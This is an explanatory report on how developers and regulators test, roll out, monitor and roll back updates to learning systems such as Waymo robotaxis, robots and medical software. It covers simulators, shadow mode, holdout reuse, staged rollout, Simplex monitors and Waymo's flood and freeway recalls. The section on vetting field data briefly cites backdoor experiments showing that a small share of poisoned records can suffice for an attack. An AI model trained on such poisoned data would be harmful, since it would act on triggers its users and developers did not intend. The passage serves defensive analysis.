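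Generative simulators raise a further problem because they learn from data what a scene should look like instead of calculating it from physical laws. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) notes that all existing procedures for establishing a simulator's credibility assume that it is physics-based. A generated scene can look plausible and still be wrong, for example if a pedestrian disappears behind a van and never comes out. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) questions whether a higher video-quality score means a better simulator. However, *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* also cites work in which generated simulations ranked robot control programs in an order that correlated with their real performance. Such a ranking helps a developer choose between programs, but even the best-ranked one may not be safe enough to release.

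### What can developers learn on real roads?

In shadow mode, a new version of the software runs on a vehicle's live sensor data while the old version stays in control. The developers record what the new version would have done. They can then test it against real weather, people and road layouts without letting it cause a crash, and without having to establish that a simulation is realistic.

Suppose the old version stops in front of the van and the new version would have reversed. The log records only what happened after the robot stopped, so the developers still don't know whether the driver would have avoided a reversing robot. The next situation in the log also follows from the old version's choice. Where the new version would have drifted towards the kerb, the old one kept the robot in the middle of the path, so the new version is never tested on the results of its drift.

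Shadow mode is most useful for finding disagreements between versions. If they disagree on one crossing in 1,000 and the robots make 50,000 crossings a day, the developers get 50 cases a day to examine. They still have to judge which version was right, and they won't notice cases where both versions make the same mistake.

On a test track, the new version controls the robot, so engineers can measure real braking distances on wet ground and see how real glare affects the sensors. They can also put a dummy in front of the robot repeatedly. But each test takes time to set up, so they can run only a small fraction of the cases they can simulate. The dummy doesn't reproduce a pedestrian's change of mind halfway across, and hired drivers who know about the test may be more alert than people on their way to work.

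Track results are still useful for checking simulators. If the robot stops in 1.2 metres on the track but 0.9 metres in the simulator, every simulated near miss that depends on braking is suspect.

Mary Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, puts more weight on physical tests than Waymo, which emphasises simulation. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) argues that experience with self-driving cars shows that real-world testing is essential for uncovering hidden failures, and warns against relying only on simulation for weapons. The school-bus fault supports her point, since Waymo first detected it through field monitoring. But physical tests can't replace simulation for events such as a child running into traffic, which would be too dangerous to stage with a real child. A sensible programme uses simulation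 to cover many situations and physical tests to check whether the simulation can be trusted.

### When tests turn into training data

Developers often try many candidate versions and release the one with the best test score. Suppose they build 20 versions, each of which would handle 90% of new situations, and test them all on the same 100 cases. The best one will score about 95% on average, by chance. On 100 new cases, that version will score about 90% on average. Choosing a version by its test score fits the software to those first 100 cases, even though no version was trained on them.

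The effect grows when developers use the results to decide what to change next. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who repeatedly used the same held-out data to choose a classifier's features. The labels were random, so no classifier could do better than chance on new data, but the chosen one seemed clearly better than chance on the held-out data.

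Dwork and colleagues' remedy limits how much each test reveals. If a model scores similarly on the training data and the held-out data, developers receive only the training score. If the scores differ, they receive the held-out score with random noise added. This lets them reuse the same held-out data many more times, but not forever. Cursor can release a version of Composer every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year, so a fixed set of tests would become unreliable much sooner than one for software updated every two months.

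Fresh hidden tests are a simpler defence. A separate team prepares cases that the developers haven't seen and tests each version on them only after it is finished. Failures that occur in use after the version is finished are a good source of these cases. Once the developers have seen a hidden case to fix a failure, the team moves it to the regression suite and replaces it with a new one. The regression suite is then used to check whether old failures have returned, and the hidden tests are used to estimate how the version will handle new cases.

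Hidden test cases don't help much if they share a flaw with the training. Waymo uses its Simulator both to train the Driver and to test it. If simulated drivers gave way too readily, the Driver could learn to pull out in front of other drivers, and this would look safe even in a new scenario in the same simulator. Nothing published suggests that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason to keep some tests on tracks, on real roads or in a simulator not used for training.

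### Testing robots that follow instructions

Regression testing is harder for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) explains that such a model can replace the separate components for perception, planning and control. Retraining the robot to grip cups could therefore alter how it sees, plans or moves, so developers can't test only the part they changed.

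The number of possible instructions adds to the coverage problem. A single kind of task with, say, 20 phrasings, 50 objects and 30 room layouts has 30,000 combinations. At two minutes each, one real robot would need about 42 days of continuous testing to try them all once. Some of these models also start from random noise when they generate a movement, so the same instruction in the same room can lead to different movements, and each case needs several runs.

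Long tasks are another difficulty, because errors accumulate. If a robot completes each step correctly 98% of the time, it will complete a 10-step task about 82% of the time and a 50-step task about 36% of the time. An update that lowers the success rate per step to 97% may look harmless in tests of single steps, but it reduces the completion rate for the 50-step task to about 22%.

Developers also need a rule for deciding whether the robot did well. Many tests check only the final state, such as whether the cup is in the sink. Valle and Arrieta (2026) point out in *MANGO* that such a check records very different failures as the same "task failure". Suppose the old version fails 10 of 100 tasks because it can't find the cup, and the new version fails 10 because it crushes the cup. Both get the same score, although the new version is more dangerous. This kind of check can also pass a robot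 that put the cup in the sink but knocked a glass onto the floor on the way.

*MANGO* is a method that automatically turns instructions into more detailed checks, so that a test can show which part of a task went wrong. But if it misread an instruction, it would produce the wrong check, and a correct robot would fail or a faulty one would pass.

Metamorphic testing lets developers test a robot without specifying the right movement for every instruction. As in the stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues, developers change an input and compare the results. For example, if they reword "put the cup in the sink" without changing its meaning, the robot's path should stay about the same. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, 2026) used five rules of this kind to test five models, with two simulated robots and four tasks. The tests revealed various kinds of failure,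 including some in which the robot completed its task. Because the same rules worked across models, robots and tasks, they are suitable for comparing successive versions of a system.

A robot that crushes the cup however someone phrases the request can still pass, because its movements are consistent across both runs. Developers therefore still need some tests with a known right answer, and real robots to confirm the results. *From Generation to Simulation* describes RoboWM-Bench, a benchmark that checks simulators in a similar way by converting movements from generated videos into robot actions and testing whether they work physically. A generated video might show a gripper lifting a wet glass smoothly, but the same movement could drop the glass in a real kitchen.

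## How do developers and regulators limit what a deployed system may learn?

No set of tests covers every situation, so developers also restrict what a system can learn and how far an update can spread before someone notices a fault. The table lists seven controls in the order developers would normally use them.

| Control | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the released model | Untested changes during use, including false lessons from hostile users | Known errors remain until the next release |
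| Vet field data | False labels, poisoned records and records that the system itself has influenced | Staff time, and the loss of some rare but genuine cases |
| Restrict which parts may change | Forgetting, and side effects on other abilities | The system learns less |
| Require approval for each release | New failures that an average score hides | Delay |
| Release in stages | The spread of a faulty version to the whole fleet | Good fixes arrive later |
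| Monitor the release, with stop conditions set in advance | Faults that the tests missed | False alarms halt good updates |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Further harm from a faulty version | The old version's faults return |

### Controls before release

A frozen model keeps the same weights between releases, so the version in use is the one that passed the tests. But a system with fixed weights can still behave differently over time, as the agents with growing memories showed. A product that relies on another company's model can also change when that company updates it. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that such devices can evolve through changes to the underlying model, the prompts or the user interface. A developer who wants to preserve the tested behaviour has to control all of these.

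Vetting means holding field records back from training until someone has checked them. Suppose a hospital wants to retrain its fracture program on 10,000 new X-rays, of which 100 have the wrong label. Reviewers catch 90 of the wrong labels but also reject 5% of the correctly labelled X-rays because they can't confirm the labels. This leaves 10 wrong labels among 9,415 records. The hospital also loses 495 good records, which may include many of the unusual fractures it most needed. A small share of bad records can still be enough for an attack, as the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues showed.

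Developers can also let only part of a system change. They might train a small add-on to a network, or allow an agent to save notes but not to rewrite its tools. This reduces forgetting, but Thede and colleagues found that models restricted in this way also learned less. Changes elsewhere in the system can still affect a locked component, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed.

Someone then has to approve the release, ideally a person who can block it and doesn't gain from an early launch. This approval step is hard to combine with updates as frequent as Composer's.

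### Staged rollout and stop conditions

In a staged rollout, developers send an update to a small part of the fleet first. The smaller that part is, the less harm a faulty update can do, but the more likely developers are to miss the fault. Suppose an update causes one incident per 100,000 miles in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. If every car received it at once, it would cause about 40 incidents in the first week. If 1% of the cars received it, they would have 0.4 incidents on average, with a 67% chance of having none. If 10% received it, the average would be four incidents and the chance of having none would be about 2%.

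The first stage should also include the conditions in which the update might fail. If an update runs only in Phoenix for a month, developers learn little about how it handles fog in San Francisco.

Regulators can similarly grant a company permission to operate in stages. Posky reports in *California to Start Ticketing Driverless Cars* that the state's new rules require 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and ten times as many for heavy trucks. A fault that causes one incident per 100,000 miles would have about a 39% chance of appearing in 50,000 miles, so a company could easily complete a phase without seeing it.

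At each stage, the developers need to know when to stop the rollout. Suppose there is normally one minor incident per 100,000 miles, and a bad update would raise that to five. The table shows how often two rules would halt the rollout after its first 100,000 miles.

| Stop condition | Chance of halting a harmless update | Chance of halting the bad update |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more incidents | 26% | 96% |
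| Four or more incidents | 2% | 73% |

A company might accept the second rule if an incident means a blocked driveway, but for injuries it should prefer the first and tolerate the false alarms. Setting the number before the rollout matters because people who want an update to succeed can usually find a reason to discount the incidents they see. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but no rule required the company to stop because of them.

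Insurers may also push companies to monitor their systems. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, insurers normally price a risk from past losses, which is difficult if the system changes after the policy begins. The firm expects some insurers to refuse or reduce cover if a company doesn't monitor its system. Logs would also help to settle claims, for example by showing which version was running during an accident.

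### What rollback can't undo

Rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. It can be fast, as when OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, but it restores only the software.

Suppose a faulty version of the fracture program runs for ten days and records 30 broken bones as healthy. The hospital reinstalls the old version, but the 30 false labels remain in the hospital's records, and the next retraining will use them. To remove them, the hospital must know which version produced each label, or re-read all the X-rays from those ten days. The same problem occurs with an agent's memory if the faulty version saved notes that the restored version can retrieve.

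Rolling back an update doesn't undo the habits people formed while it was in use. If a new version of a delivery robot always gives way, cyclists may learn to ride close in front of it. After a rollback to a version that gives way less often, those cyclists are in more danger than they were before the update. The old version passed its tests when people behaved differently around the robot, so the developers would have to test it again with people's new behavior.

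### Operating limits in Waymo's flood recall

If neither the new nor the old version is safe in some situation, a company can keep the system out of it. This changes the operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed, and drove on. The water swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

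That same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. The limits reached all 3,791 affected vehicles within the day. By comparison, Waymo took almost two weeks to install its school-bus fix. Waymo was still developing the final flood remedy when it filed the recall report, and NHTSA wrote to the company, telling it to describe the remedy in an amended report.

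The limits made cars less likely to meet a flood but did not fix the fault in the cars. They also depended on someone predicting the flood. On 20 May, a sudden storm in Atlanta trapped an empty Waymo car before the National Weather Service had issued any warning. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that its own triggers had not taken effect yet either (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). Another car took a journalist through flooded streets several times that day before leaving her stranded. Waymo then paused service in six southern cities, including Atlanta and San Antonio.

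Flooding was still a problem in November. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes traffic jams on 18 November caused by cars that couldn't get through flooded streets. Five days later, Waymo paused rides across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived, according to *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026). Pausing on a forecast avoids the problem in Atlanta, where the warning came too late, but passengers also lose service on dry streets and on days when the predicted storm doesn't arrive.

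### How the freeway limits failed

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and its cars started entering construction zones the following spring. The table combines Waymo's amended NHTSA filing with later dates from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on a second recall.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
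| From 20 April | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving until new precautions are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again while it looks for the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
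| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight more times |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the conditions in which its cars may use freeways |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 10 and 11 November | Waymo tightens its limits, and California bans its driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo's filing describes the April precautions only in general terms, saying they "included improved awareness and response to freeway closures". Those precautions would have suited what happened in Phoenix, where the closures were planned and the cars entered by ramps with closure signs. A company that knows the closure schedule can keep its cars off those ramps.

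In the Bay Area, the cars were already on the freeway, in an open lane beside a closed one. They crossed the line of cones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. To prevent this, the software needs to know which lane is closed, not just that the freeway has roadworks, and has to treat entering that lane as worse than the hazard it is trying to avoid. It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo had advance information about these closures. If it did, the cars failed to act on that information. Otherwise, the data behind the April precautions was incomplete.

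The 19 May restrictions were more cautious because they were to last until Waymo had found and addressed the causes. An early version of the filing with NHTSA, dated 17 June, described the remedy as not yet deployed. According to the amended version of 2 July, the update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

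The update did not end the problem. Cars entered construction zones 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and entered closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days to 9 November, counting only the events that Waymo listed. The fleet had grown, and Waymo hasn't published the freeway mileage for either period, so the rate per mile may have fallen. The definitions used for the two counts may also differ. Waymo attributes the later events to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Tiền Phong mentions lanes closed by patrol cars and work vehicles as well as cones, and a police car that slows traffic to clear a lane doesn't appear in any schedule of roadworks.

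The limits of 6 November also failed, after three days. Waymo could hardly have solved the problem by rolling back its software, because versions from before June had the fault that led to the first recall. In mid-November, Waymo halted driverless freeway trips across the US. A complete halt is much harder to get wrong than a partial limit, because no one has to predict where the closures will be.

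California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways on 11 November. The DMV cited three cars that entered a construction zone on Highway 101 on 5 November and one that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that Waymo must show its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the ban ends. Waymo can continue freeway tests with a person behind the wheel, which lets it collect the data it needs for a fix.

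Waymo said none of the closed-lane events in the autumn caused a collision or injury. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argued in June that a service unable to detect cones and closure signs reliably "was not ready for highway operation". That criticism is fair for the launch, because construction zones are common on American freeways. Operating limits are a poor permanent solution for the same reason. A robotaxi can avoid a few roads that flood, but it can't avoid all roadworks and still offer a useful freeway service.

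### A simpler controller in reserve

Operating limits keep a machine away from danger. A runtime safeguard acts when the machine is already close to it. One well-known form is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify and may have learned its behaviour from data
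- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers have verified
- a monitor, which hands control to the simple one before the machine reaches a state from which it could no longer be brought to safety

Developers can then retrain the complex controller more freely, because its mistakes matter less as long as the monitor steps in early enough. For a delivery robot whose simple controller just brakes, the monitor has to hand over while the distance to the nearest person is still at least

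v × t + v²/(2a)

where v is the robot's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the rate at which they slow it. At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1.5 m/s², this is 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres.

Suppose a child steps out from behind a van, one metre ahead of the robot. Even if the monitor reacts at once and the brakes work perfectly, the robot is still moving at about 0.8 m/s when it reaches the child. The guarantee holds only if the monitor detects the danger early enough for the robot to stop. Designers can make the robot slow down wherever something blocks its view, but then deliveries take longer. If the monitor intervenes too readily, the simple controller drives most of the time and the company gains little from the learning.

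A safeguard of this type would suit the error behind one of Waymo's two recalls better than the other. In San Antonio, the car had detected the water but continued at a lower speed. A monitor with a fixed rule to stop for water that might be too deep could have made it stop. In the construction zones, the software may not have recognised the closure, in which case a monitor that relied on the same perception would have missed it too. The monitor would need separate information, for instance from a second detector that developers train and test independently.

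The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot on a pavement, but a car that stops in a fast lane can cause a crash. A robotaxi's fallback therefore has to include finding somewhere to pull over, which is difficult and much harder to verify than braking.

### What the rules allow

Rules differ over whether a system may change after approval, and who has to agree to the change.

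The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies get permission for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The final guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). The company submits the plan with its first application, and the FDA authorises the changes as part of that application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The company can then make each covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

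A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release, and assesses the benefits and risks. For the fracture program, a plan might allow retraining twice a year on X-rays that two radiologists have labelled. It might allow release only if the new version detects at least 95% of fractures overall and does no worse at any single hospital. Extending the program to tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

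A strength of this arrangement is that the company must choose its tests before it knows the results. But the plan depends on the quality of its labels. If the plan let the company use the program's own uncorrected decisions as labels, each version could pass its tests while missing more fractures than the last.

The FDA has not decided how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. The discussion paper recognises that such devices may keep adjusting after release, and raises the question of how to monitor an underlying model that another company controls. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical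 robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for guidance in fiscal year 2027.

Under Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Article 15(4) requires developers of such systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain.

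These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duties also don't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves largely to separate EU laws.

Aviation regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats "learned" AI and "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation, as different safety problems. Applicants therefore have some guidance for frozen networks but very little for networks that learn in flight.

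UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates for road vehicles in the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan but not the United States. A manufacturer must assess whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved and, if it does, get the approval extended before release. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or reach a safe state. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to comply with these rules. The rules control the release of updates but barely address what a system learns from its data.

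In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Waymo doesn't need federal approval before it changes its software. This lets a company correct a dangerous fault within days, but it also allowed the faulty school-bus release onto the road without an outside check. NHTSA acts when it suspects a defect, as in its query about the school-bus fix. States can respond faster than a federal investigation, as California did with its freeway ban.

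The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 focuses on retesting. After the operational tests of an autonomous weapon, any further change requires new checks that critical safety features still work, including regression tests of the software. Any new operating state created by the change needs more testing. Senior officials must also review the weapon again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those they approved. These requirements would be hard to meet with a weapon that learned continuously, because each change would require another round of tests.

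### Should a deployed system stay frozen?

The main argument for freezing a deployed model is that the developers' test results still apply to it. After an accident, investigators can also examine the same model that was running when it happened, and hostile users can't teach a frozen model anything.

Opponents point out that a frozen system keeps its errors and can get worse as the world changes. Waymo's other recall of 19 November shows how long a correction can take. In May, one of its cars stopped at a junction for a police officer directing traffic. Other vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car set off and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, about half a year later. Continuous learning might not have corrected the error any sooner, but cars can repeat an error until it is fixed.

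A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a frozen system has d more incidents a month for each month since its last update, and each update causes u incidents on average by adding new faults. If the developers update it every T months, the average number of extra incidents per month is

dT/2 + u/T

This is lowest when T = √(2u/d). The table uses d = 2 and u = 4.

| Time between updates | Incidents from ageing | Incidents from new faults | Total per month |
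|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| One month | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Two months | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Six months | 6.0 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| One year | 12.0 | 0.3 | 12.3 |

In this example, updating every two months is better than updating constantly or freezing the system for a year. If better testing reduced u from 4 to 1, the best interval would be one month and the total would fall to two incidents. These results depend on the optimistic assumption that every update fully repairs the effects of ageing. A company that discovers a serious fault shouldn't wait for the scheduled update.

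The best interval therefore depends on the system. Air behaves much as it did ten years ago, and a faulty aircraft update could kill hundreds of people, so d is small, u is large, and aviation regulators have good reason to prefer frozen models. Frequent updates make more sense for a coding assistant, because its users change their tools every few months and can usually undo a bad edit. The best interval for robotaxis is harder to judge, because roadworks and traffic change daily but a faulty update can injure people. Companies would need to measure d and u for their own fleets, and neither figure is public for Waymo.
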